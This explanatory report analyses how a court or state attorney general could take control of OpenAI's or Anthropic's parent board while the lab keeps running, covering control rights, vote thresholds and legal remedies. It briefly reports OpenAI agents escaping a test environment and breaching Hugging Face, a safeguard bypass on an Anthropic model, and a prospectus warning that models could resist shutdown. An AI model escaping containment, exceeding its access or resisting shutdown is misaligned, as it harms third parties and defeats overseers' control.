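# How a regulator could take control of a frontier AI lab's parent board while the lab keeps running

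## What would it mean to take over a lab's parent board and leave the lab running?

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models and sells access to them. The best-known examples are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both have an unusual way of choosing directors. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the company that runs OpenAI, and a group of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects directors at Anthropic. The founders of both labs wanted a stated public purpose to counterbalance investors' interests.

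That design also lets a government intervene through the governing body. An attorney general or a court that took charge of that body could, in principle, change who runs the lab without interfering with its computers or customers. As of December 2026, nobody is publicly known to have done this to an AI lab, so the evidence on whether it would work comes from statutes, corporate documents and the takeovers of other institutions, such as charities, banks and manufacturers.

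Below, the parent board is the governing body that can appoint or remove the directors of the company that runs the lab. The operating company is the company that runs the lab, together with its subsidiaries. It employs the staff, trains the models and serves the customers. An appointed controller is any person whom a court or regulator appoints to exercise the parent board's powers.

### How control travels down

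In an ordinary American corporation, the stockholders elect the directors, the directors hire and dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive directs everybody else. A parent is an organisation that has the votes, or some special right, to choose the directors of another company, called its subsidiary. The parent can remove directors who defy it, and the directors can dismiss a chief executive who defies them, sometimes within a day. The parent does not run the subsidiary from day to day and has no authority to give orders to its engineers.

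OpenAI was still planning its present structure when the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2025) wrote *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*. The company was moving from a capped-profit form, which limited investors' returns, to a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose along with the stockholders' interests. Frazier warned that unless the nonprofit had the power to appoint and remove the new company's directors, the people charged with enforcing the lab's mission might have little means of doing so.

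Suppose a court replaces the OpenAI Foundation's board with an appointed controller. The controller would use the Foundation's special shares, called Class N stock, to remove directors of the operating company and name others. The new directors would instruct the chief executive or replace him, and whoever held the post would instruct the staff. Replacing the operating company's directors matters because, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site critical of the company, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the operating company's board. A court order that removed all 11 from the Foundation would leave those nine on the operating company's board until the controller voted them out.

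Very little has to change below the directors. The operating company is a legal person that rents the servers, owes the wages and signs the customer contracts in its own name, and it remains so whoever sits on its board. Listed companies sometimes replace most of their directors after a contested vote, and their customers seldom notice.

The exceptions are mostly contractual. Many loan, supply and licence agreements contain a change-of-control clause, which lets the other side end or renegotiate the deal when control of the company passes to someone new. Whether putting a court's appointee in charge of the parent would count depends on the wording of each clause, so a regulator would want to read the important ones before asking for the order.

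### Who the outsider might be

American law has several names for the outsider, which roughly indicate how much power the person has. A statute or court order sets the exact powers in each case.

A conservator takes the most control. It is a person or agency that takes over the powers of a company's directors and owners under a statute, in order to keep the business running. The existing board keeps no powers, and the stockholders lose their votes until the conservatorship ends. Congress has written such statutes for banks and for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

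A receiver is a person whom a court appoints to hold and manage property or an organisation during or after a lawsuit. A receiver over a whole organisation takes over management from the board and may sell the organisation's assets if the court agrees. A court can also limit a receiver to a single asset. Here that could be a block of shares that carries the right to appoint directors, and the parent's old board would keep control of the rest of its affairs.

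Delaware, where OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both incorporated, has a milder option, the custodian. The Court of Chancery, the state's business court, appoints a custodian to act for a corporation, normally to continue its business rather than wind it up. The court can give the custodian all of the board's powers or only a tie-breaking vote when directors are deadlocked. For a trust or charity, a court may instead appoint an interim trustee, who holds a seat, with all its powers, until a permanent successor takes over.

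An independent monitor takes the least control from the board. The monitor inspects the organisation and reports to a court or regulator while the existing board stays in office. Monitors can embarrass a board, and their reports can supply evidence for a stronger intervention, but they cannot vote, hire or dismiss. Even a monitor who inspects intrusively is therefore not an appointed controller.

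### Fines, withdrawal orders, nationalisation and bankruptcy

Governments have other ways of dealing with a lab, and public debate tends to run them together with a change of control.

A fine takes a company's money but leaves its directors in place. California's attorney general enforces SB 53, the state's 2025 frontier AI law, through a civil penalty, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. Regulators often ask for a court order on conduct as well. Bloomberg Law reported in *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) that Florida's suit seeks penalties and a ban on collecting certain data from children under 13 without parental consent. California's lawsuit of November 2026 asks a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the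 Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The existing board would carry out any such order.

A withdrawal order takes a model out of service. The federal government came close to this in 2026, when it directed a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 over a reported way to bypass its safeguards. According to the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, officials, labs and cloud providers improvised the decision, and it was not settled who had the authority to make it.

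The Governor of California recommended in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could use this power when a company refuses to contain a system, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The order would take effect at once and a court would review it afterwards, as UA.News reported in *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat.

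The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Anthropic has been lobbying for its own bill, under which the Commerce Department would take its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to halt a release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Both bills would leave the lab's directors in office, and they would still decide what to train next.

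Nationalisation changes who owns a company. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would levy a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies, payable in shares to a public fund (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). Before the bill was introduced, PYMNTS reported that the government would hold voting shares and have equal representation on each board (*Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*). The government would therefore gain its board seats through ownership, and existing investors would give up half the company.

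An appointed controller would use existing voting rights, and shareholders would keep their shares. The Cairo Review lists compensation and constitutional questions among the obstacles to a direct state takeover of a lab, and describes the United States as "not close to formal nationalization". Leaving ownership unchanged should weaken claims for compensation, though investors whose shares fell in value would probably sue anyway.

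Bankruptcy is of little use to a regulator worried about safety at a solvent lab. A company in financial distress asks a federal court for protection, or its creditors bring it there, and the procedure exists to preserve value for those creditors or divide it among them. In an American reorganisation the existing managers usually stay on, and creditors cannot force a nonprofit into bankruptcy.

However, a long shutdown could bankrupt a lab, because it would still owe money for computing after it stopped selling. According to *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80 per cent of it non-cancellable.

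### Why keep the lab running?

The most obvious reason to keep the lab running is the number of people who use it. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. That number is a poor measure of dependence, since many of those users could switch to a rival's chatbot the same day. Switching would be much harder for organisations that have built a model into their own software, and some of these are government bodies. According to The Cairo Review, Anthropic had put Claude into government and classified systems before its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026.

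An attorney general who supervises charities has a further reason to keep the lab running. Much of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is its stake in the operating company, so closing the business would destroy a large part of the charitable property the official is supposed to protect. Closing the lab could also put its model weights at risk. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it. The operating company employs the people who guard the weights, and a lab that is closing down will struggle to keep its security staff.

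One reason a regulator might want control of the board as well is that orders about products miss much of what a lab does. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI Kill Switch Act followed within days. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing, but this breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. A board can control training runs and internal tests through its authority over the people who order them.

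In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) similarly argue for writing AI statutes around large developers rather than particular models. They argue that risk increasingly depends on the surrounding software and computing power as well as the model, and that rules tied to a model's characteristics quickly go out of date. Their proposal suggests that the company is the right target, but it concerns whom a statute should cover and doesn't directly support replacing a board.

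All this assumes that the service is worth keeping, and it may not be. The Common Dreams piece argues that no payment can make up for a catastrophe, so the public needs an authority that can halt the activity beforehand, and that the United States has none for frontier AI. It cites Anthropic's draft prospectus, in which the company reportedly warns investors that its models could "resist shutdown". If a regulator believed that of a model now serving customers, it would be odd to appoint a new board to keep offering it, and the state would be endorsing a dangerous service. A controller told to preserve the business would also face the computing bills, and would have the old board's reasons for not stopping.

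This is a strong objection to a takeover whose terms put continuity first. It is weaker against takeovers in general, because a controller could withdraw the model that caused the alarm while keeping the staff, the security and the other models in place. If the danger lies in one released model, though, a withdrawal order is quicker than a takeover and better suited. Replacing the board makes more sense when the regulator no longer trusts the people in charge to obey an order or to report honestly on what their systems are doing.

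### The position in December 2026

As of the start of December 2026, no court or regulator was publicly known to have taken over an AI lab's parent board, and neither Congress nor California had passed a law for that purpose.

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sought a related remedy as a private plaintiff. He asked a federal court to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, and to undo the restructuring. In May 2026, the jury took about 90 minutes to find that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed, according to *Мъск загуби делото срещу OpenAI* in the Bulgarian newspaper Сега. His lawyer said they would appeal. Because the verdict was based on timing, it gives little guidance on whether a court would remove a lab's leaders if a regulator asked in time.

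The federal bills were all still pending. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). One of its two lead sponsors was still reworking the text in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Two bills to ban superintelligence would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, and both were in committee when The Standard published *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

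Going by the published descriptions, no bill would let an official take over a parent board's existing powers, and only the Sanders stock plan would put government appointees on a board. Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, but the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that divided government left the scope and timing of any new law uncertain. California's shutdown power also needed legislation, and the state's lawmakers were not due back until 7 December.

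A regulator who wanted to try would have to work from general law, and would need a legal ground, a control right to seize, and the practical ability to run the company afterwards. The last is easy to underrate. OpenAI's board used its power to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days. Mira Murati, who briefly replaced him, later testified that the company had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

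## Which rights decide who governs OpenAI and Anthropic?

Until October 2025, a regulator who took control of OpenAI's nonprofit board would have controlled the business directly, because the company had no separate board of directors. A restructuring that month created one, so a regulator would now have to work through two boards, linked by a special class of shares. Anthropic has a trust in a similar position, but its trustees appoint only some of the company's directors, and no public official clearly supervises the trustees.

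### OpenAI before the restructuring

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The subsidiary was a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners can arrange its management largely as they like in a contract called an operating agreement. Bloomberg Law explained that the nonprofit controlled the subsidiary through a holding company in which employees and investors had stakes. The operating agreement put the nonprofit's mission ahead of profit, according to Not For Private Gain, a campaign by legal advocates and former OpenAI staff against the company's restructuring.

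Under this capped-profit structure, the earliest investors could receive at most 100 times what they invested, so a stake of $10 million could return no more than $1 billion. The nonprofit had a right to everything above the cap.

Bylaws from January 2016 let a majority of the nonprofit's directors add or remove board members, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. A simple majority could also dismiss the chief executive, as it did with Sam Altman in November 2023 without telling the board's chair beforehand, Fortune (2023) reported.

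In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end this control and leave the nonprofit as a grant-making charity with a minority stake. The attorneys general of California and Delaware pressed it to reconsider, and in May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would control a new public benefit corporation instead. OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025, dropping the profit cap and renaming the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation then held 26 per cent of the ordinary equity, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent.

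Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the Foundation's new control rights a "significant downgrade" from the nonprofit's earlier power to manage the company, but a large improvement on the 2024 proposal.

### What the Foundation can do now

Most of the current rights appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which the state and OpenAI signed the day before the restructuring closed. Under paragraph 2, the Foundation controls the operating company as long as it holds the Class N stock. The Foundation's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the operating company's directors. It can also remove them, but the memorandum does not describe that power as "sole".

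The omission is deliberate. Not For Private Gain cites the operating company's certificate of incorporation to show that stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote. They need the Foundation's agreement to remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

Investors might be able to remove a controller's nominees, but they could not put their own people on the board, because only the Foundation could fill the vacancies. Removal would also be difficult. If each share carries one vote and the stakes are as they were at closing, the Foundation could vote its 26 per cent against it. The other holders would then need about nine-tenths of the remaining shares, which they could not reach without Microsoft. Removal will become easier as OpenAI issues new shares and the Foundation's percentage falls.

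Under paragraph 2, the Foundation's board may also give up its Class N stock, so a board that expected a takeover might try to surrender control before a court could act. The board would have to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, which is probably enough time to ask a judge to stop it.

Paragraph 7 adds a list of vetoes. The operating company needs the Foundation's written approval to:

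- amend its corporate governance guidelines or its stated mission;
- merge, or sell material assets;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create other shares that vote on directors, with an exception for some issues of Class B stock;
- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that singles out the Class N holder for harm.

These vetoes would be useful in the first days of a takeover, when a hostile operating board might try to sell the business or create rival voting shares. The Foundation has no veto over ordinary decisions, such as the budget, the research programme or the choice of products, except where safety and security are involved.

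Paragraph 8 requires the operating company's directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security matters. On everything else, they must balance the mission against those interests, like the directors of any public benefit corporation. A controller's nominees could therefore delay a dangerous model without having to justify the lost revenue to investors. They would have less protection if they cut prices or gave up a profitable line of business for reasons unrelated to safety.

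Under paragraphs 9 to 11, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees safety practices in model development and deployment across OpenAI. It can require safety measures, up to halting a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract between the Foundation and the operating company is supposed to give the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the operating company's. The chair may still attend all of the operating company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

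The SSC may be more useful than the Class N stock to a regulator that needs to act quickly. A controller with the powers of the Foundation's board could presumably choose the committee's members, and the committee could halt a release without replacing any director of the operating company. The committee's power over training and internal testing, where the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face began, is less clear. Its authority rests partly on a September 2024 board resolution and on the contract with the operating company, and OpenAI has published neither.

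Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained almost the same terms and set them out in a Statement of No Objection. Her office's summary, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025), contains the same distinction between a sole power to appoint and a power to remove that is not described as sole, the same rule on safety decisions and the same powers for the SSC. Only California obtained promises about keeping OpenAI's headquarters in the state. California's terms are in an agreement signed by both sides, with a clause that sends disputes to a San Francisco court, while Delaware's statement sets out the conditions on which Jennings chose not to object.

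### How many votes would it take?

The operating company's board has nine known directors, all of whom also sit on the Foundation's board of 11. Altman is the only one who works for the company. The thresholds below assume that every director votes and that the Foundation's board decides by simple majority, Delaware's default.

| Decision | Who decides | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint or remove the operating company's directors through the Class N stock | The Foundation's 11 directors | 6 |
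| Dismiss the chief executive | The operating company's 8 directors who are not employees | 6 |
| Remove directors against the Foundation's wishes | The operating company's stockholders | Two-thirds of the votes, for at most 3 of the 9 directors in 12 months |

OpenAI adopted its current rule on dismissing the chief executive in October 2025, according to documents that David Schizer, a Columbia law professor, analysed as an expert witness for Elon Musk in Musk's lawsuit. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026) reports that dismissal now requires two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors, where a simple majority of the nonprofit's board used to be enough. Delaware allows this because a corporation's bylaws can set how it removes its officers, as an article on JD Supra notes.

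Suppose first that no court is involved and the Foundation's directors turn against the company's management. The two who sit only on the Foundation's board would need the votes of four of the other nine. Those four would be voting to replace colleagues they run the operating company with, and perhaps themselves.

A court-appointed controller with all the powers of the Foundation's board could sign a document removing any or all of the operating company's nine directors and naming others, without a Foundation board vote. To replace the chief executive, he would need the support of six of the eight non-employee directors. He would have to replace at least six of them if all eight incumbents opposed him, or at least four if two supported him. Removing Altman as a director would not by itself end his employment as chief executive.

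Once a court had put the controller in place, changing the chief executive might in theory take a day or two, although getting the court's order would probably take much longer. OpenAI describes the Foundation as able to replace directors "at any time", and the California memorandum sets no waiting period. The new operating board would then have to act. Delaware law lets directors act without a meeting only if they all consent in writing, so a single holdout could insist on a meeting and on whatever notice the bylaws require. The controller could avoid that problem by replacing the whole board.

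The two-thirds rule is therefore a serious obstacle for a divided board but a minor one for a controller who can choose the directors. The controller might also ask the new directors to repeal the rule, unless OpenAI has protected that bylaw against amendment.

### Has OpenAI kept to the terms?

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed 20 commitments from the two agreements. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed compliance on eight, mostly because there was no public evidence either way. It rated three as potentially breached: the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety, the duty to give the Foundation adequate resources, and the requirement that most of the operating company's directors be independent. One was partly met, one was uncertain and two were not yet due. The reviewers are critics of OpenAI and had only public information, so their ratings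 are useful for deciding what to investigate but are not findings of breach.

The best evidence that the controls work is the testimony that Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, gave in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that it had caused other delays by requesting more information before its final review, and that the company had not pushed back. The public does not know which models these were or why the committee was worried. Still, the testimony shows that the SSC has used its power and that the company has complied, at least when the committee wanted a delay rather than a cancellation.

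The evidence that the Foundation has the capacity to oversee the operating company is much weaker. Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation had any staff for this oversight, though it had hired people to make grants. It had no chief executive either. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the public benefit corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company told the SSC about the escapes from its test environments that led up to the Hugging Face breach.

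A controller would inherit the formal power to halt a release, but almost nobody at the Foundation could advise him on whether to use it. He would therefore have to rely on the operating company's own staff, whose help the Foundation has a contractual right to request.

A Foundation director who also sits on the operating company's board is supervising himself, and if his own company does business with OpenAI, he has one more reason to go easy on it. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY to both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Their companies are both OpenAI customers. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company that partners with OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. None of this proves that a director has acted improperly.

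Paragraph 14 of the memorandum was meant to reduce the overlap. It required at least one "current" Foundation director besides the SSC's chair to serve only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026. OpenAI met the deadline by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September. He also joined the SSC, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, and wrote at the time that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

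It is debatable whether this is what California bargained for. OpenAI had said that a second Foundation director would "transition" to the Foundation's board alone, which suggests that an existing director would leave the operating company's board. Instead, it recruited a newcomer, and all the directors with two seats kept both. Delaware's version requires only two directors who don't sit on the operating company's board, which Christiano's appointment plainly satisfies. The word "current" in California's version could mean current when the parties signed or current when the year was up. Even *OpenAI Report Card*, which is hostile to the company, accepts that the appointment met the requirement, though barely.

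The other item not yet due in September was the first public report on progress toward the mission, which paragraph 17 requires "at least annually". OpenAI had not published one when Not For Private Gain finished its review, and it is unclear whether it has since. The memorandum sets no exact date for the report, so a short delay would be a weak basis for legal action.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 for public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The suit is apparently not over these terms, but the attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth". If he could prove that the directors prioritized growth in their decisions on safety, that would come close to a breach of paragraph 8.

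### What would a share listing change?

OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a listing in June 2026, as AP (2026) reported, and in December it was hoping to list in 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. The memorandum has no provision ending the Foundation's rights when OpenAI lists. They last as long as the Foundation holds the Class N stock, and the operating company cannot weaken them without the Foundation's approval. The risk is that the Foundation will approve, because bankers and new investors may ask for simpler voting rights, and nine of the 11 people who would decide for the Foundation are also directors of the company seeking to raise money. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N rights and the SSC's contractual rights will survive.

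New shares sold in a listing would dilute the Foundation's 26 per cent, making the Foundation easier to outvote when stockholders use their removal power. But a two-thirds majority is harder to organise among thousands of public investors than among a few large ones. A regulator could also learn from a listing how far the SSC's approval right extends, because American companies that sell shares to the public normally have to file their certificate, bylaws and important contracts.

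### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has already gone public. On 26 October it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies publish before selling shares to the public, and its shares were trading by early December. Like OpenAI's operating company, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but it has no charity above it. Its parent board is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which dates from 2023.

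The trust owns a single Class T share, which gives it the power to elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. The share pays nothing and generally carries no vote on ordinary stockholder business. The trust is supposed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company and with expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. If all five seats were filled and the trustees decided by simple majority, three people could determine who controlled the board.

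*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post published shortly before the prospectus, examined the company's certificate of incorporation. Of the board's seven seats at the time, common stockholders elected two, held by Dario and Daniela Amodei, preferred stockholders elected one, and the trust elected four. But one of the trust's seats was empty, which left the board evenly split between its three directors and three others, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. A majority of the authorised seats therefore gives little control until those seats are filled. A controller who took over the trust would have wanted to fill the vacancy first.

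Anthropic's trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to act through the directors they elect. OpenAI works in roughly the same way, except that its Foundation can replace every director of the operating company. Whoever controlled Anthropic's trust could replace only the directors it elects, and the board would still include others they could not remove.

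The listing has strengthened those other people. A company called Founder LLC, which belongs to Anthropic's seven co-founders, now holds one Class F share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general stockholder matters. These include elections for the seats that the trust does not fill. Issuing more shares does not dilute that percentage, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. Employees have a separate Class E, which votes on a limited list of matters. (Anthropic also has a Class N for business partners. It generally has no vote and nothing to do with OpenAI's Class N.)

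Anthropic said in 2023 that sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, so that the company could correct the experiment if it went wrong. Any such mechanism had to be in the trust agreement, because loops found nothing in the certificate that let other stockholders overrule the trust. The agreement was still not public in October 2026. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) read the prospectus and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

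If Mowshowitz is right, this is a greater obstacle to a regulator than anything in OpenAI's documents. A court could put a controller in charge of the trust, and the controller could install a new board majority. The founders and employees could then vote to strip the trust of its power. They would be exercising a right that Anthropic had disclosed to its investors, so the controller would probably need a further court order to stop them. At OpenAI, the stockholders cannot take away the Foundation's right to appoint directors unless the Foundation agrees.

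Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Class T share. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions even if the share passed to someone with no commitment to its mission. A controller would also be bound by those provisions and could not tell the directors to ignore the company's public benefit purpose. Once most of the co-founders have left and the Class F share has gone with them, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Companies have traditionally used staggered terms to slow hostile takeovers.

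### A charity and a private trust

The OpenAI Foundation is a charity, so it has no owner who can sue if its directors neglect its purpose. American law gives that power to the state attorney general. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, whom the Delaware Department of Justice identifies in OpenAI's case as "all of humanity". California supervises charitable assets in the state even when the charity is incorporated elsewhere. Both attorneys general therefore already have a recognised role if they want to challenge the Foundation's directors.

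Anthropic, by contrast, set up the LTBT as a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim and has no named beneficiaries. Such trusts face the same problem of who will enforce them, but the enforcer is usually a private party named in the trust document. If the document names nobody, a court can appoint someone. Anthropic's legal advisers wrote in 2023 that the company could enforce the trust, as could groups of stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough, but they did not mention an attorney general.

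The regulator's remaining options are less obvious. One is to try to persuade a court that a trust for the long-term benefit of humanity is charitable in substance, whatever its founders called it, and that the attorney general may therefore supervise it. The argument is reasonable because the law has long treated benefits to the public at large as charitable. But the trust gives no money away, and its only known asset is a share with the power to decide who runs a business. No court is known to have ruled on the question. A stockholder or the company itself could bring the case instead, but they have the least reason to want a state official in charge. The regulator might do better to proceed against Anthropic as a corporation rather than against the trust.

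Other frontier labs offer a regulator even less. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) groups Google DeepMind with OpenAI and Anthropic because DeepMind also claims to work for humanity's benefit. But DeepMind is part of Alphabet, and no foundation or trust chooses Alphabet's directors. Meta also develops its models inside the company. The founders hold most of the votes at both companies, so a regulator who wanted to change who governs the lab would have to take on the board of a company that also runs a search engine or several social networks.

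## What can a state attorney general or a court do to a lab's parent board under present law?

The attorneys general of California and Delaware can both sue the OpenAI Foundation, and a judge who found serious misconduct could give an outsider control of its votes. No statute sets out this process, so the officials would have to combine charity, corporate and consumer law, much of which legislators wrote for ordinary charities or feuding business partners. A state has far fewer legal tools to use against Anthropic's trustees.

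### Why charities answer to the attorney general

A charity has no owners to police it. The people it exists to help are often too numerous or too loosely defined to sue, and donors normally give up their say when they donate. English law therefore let the Crown's attorney general enforce charitable gifts on the public's behalf, and the American states kept this arrangement.

An attorney general can enforce a charity's purpose and its directors' duties, but can't overrule an honest decision just because he disagrees with it. Suppose the Foundation's directors studied the evidence on a risky model and let the company train it, believing that this served the mission. They would have a decent defence even if most outsiders thought them reckless. To override them, a state needs proof of something worse, such as disloyalty, concealment or a failure to pay attention at all.

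California's main statute is the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act, which starts at section 12580 of the Government Code. Delaware has no supervisory code on that scale. Its attorney general relies mostly on common-law powers and on the Court of Chancery.

### The remedies, from mildest to most severe

| Remedy | Main legal basis | Who can ask for it | What they must show | Effect on the operating company |
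|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information demand | California Government Code 12588 and 11180 onward | Attorney general | A subject within the office's powers | It has to answer |
| Injunction | California Corporations Code 5142; Business and Professions Code 17203 | Attorney general; under 5142 also the charity, its directors and officers, and some others | A breach of charitable trust, or an unfair business practice | Depends on the order |
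| Contract enforcement | The California memorandum, paragraph 24 | California's attorney general | A broken term | Usually small |
| Independent monitor | A court's power to shape an injunction, or a settlement | A party to the case | That an order alone may not secure compliance | Inspection, with the same managers |
| Removal of directors | California Corporations Code 5223; Delaware corporation law 225(c) | California: attorney general, a director or enough members. Delaware: the corporation, or a member on its behalf | California: dishonesty, gross abuse or breach of duty. Delaware: an earlier judgment of disloyalty or a related felony conviction, bad faith and irreparable harm | Its own directors stay for the time being |
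| Custodian or receiver | Delaware 226 and Chancery's general powers; California Code of Civil Procedure 564 and Business and Professions Code 17203 | Varies by statute | Deadlock, grave misconduct, or property or rights at risk | It keeps running |
| Dissolution | California Corporations Code 6511; Delaware 284 | Attorney general | Serious offences against corporate or charity law, or abuse of corporate powers | Its controlling shares need a new owner |

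An attorney general would first demand information, because the company holds most of the evidence needed for any other step. Under section 12588, California's attorney general can make a charity's officers testify under oath and hand over records, and can ask a court to compel anyone who refuses. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports Attorney General Rob Bonta's allegation that OpenAI answered his subpoenas about the Hugging Face breach with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Other states also wanted answers, and Pennsylvania joined a coalition to demand them, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office).

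An injunction is the quickest way to stop an action. In California, if a statute provides for an injunction and the public official seeking it will probably win at trial, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant, though the defendant can rebut this. A judge could forbid the Foundation's directors from giving away their voting rights, or order them to hire staff for the SSC and appoint a monitor to check that they did.

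Removing a director requires much more evidence. The most specific allegation so far comes from EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations. *OpenAI Report Card* says that Altman, the Foundation director Adam D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the California memorandum. ArcaMax reported that the coalition told Bonta this was evidence of self-dealing under section 5233 of the Corporations Code. However, section 5233 covers contracts that the charity itself signs, and the operating company presumably signed this one. The allegation might still help to show disloyalty, but it isn't a sufficient case for removal by itself.

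Delaware's removal statute is slower. It first requires a court judgment that a director was disloyal, or a felony conviction connected with the director's duties. The corporation, or a stockholder acting for it, must then bring a second case and prove that the director acted in bad faith and that only removal will prevent irreparable harm. The statute does not list the attorney general among those who may bring that case. The two cases could easily take years, and the model that caused the alarm would be obsolete by then.

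Delaware's custodian statute, section 226, would be of little use to a regulator. It lets the Court of Chancery appoint a custodian when directors are too divided to act and the business is suffering, or when the owners cannot elect a board. Only a stockholder can apply. In a charity without stock, a member can apply instead, because section 114 reads "stockholders" as "members", as Justia's *§ 114. Application of chapter to nonstock corporations* (2012) shows. The attorney general receives only a copy of the application, within a week, according to FindLaw's *§ 226. Appointment of custodian or receiver of corporation on deadlock* (2026). A regulator would usually be objecting to a lab board that is united, and section 226 does not address that problem.

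Chancery is also cautious when directors really are divided. In December 2014 it refused to appoint an interim custodian for TransPerfect, whose two directors were deadlocked, as were its stockholders (Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Refuses to Appoint Temporary Custodian for Deadlocked Company*, 2014). The following year, it ordered the sale of the company under section 226, even though the business was solvent and very profitable (Delaware Business Court Insider's *Chancery Orders Sale of Solvent Company to Resolve Board Deadlock*, 2015). The court would probably also refuse at first if a state asked it to put someone in place before trial.

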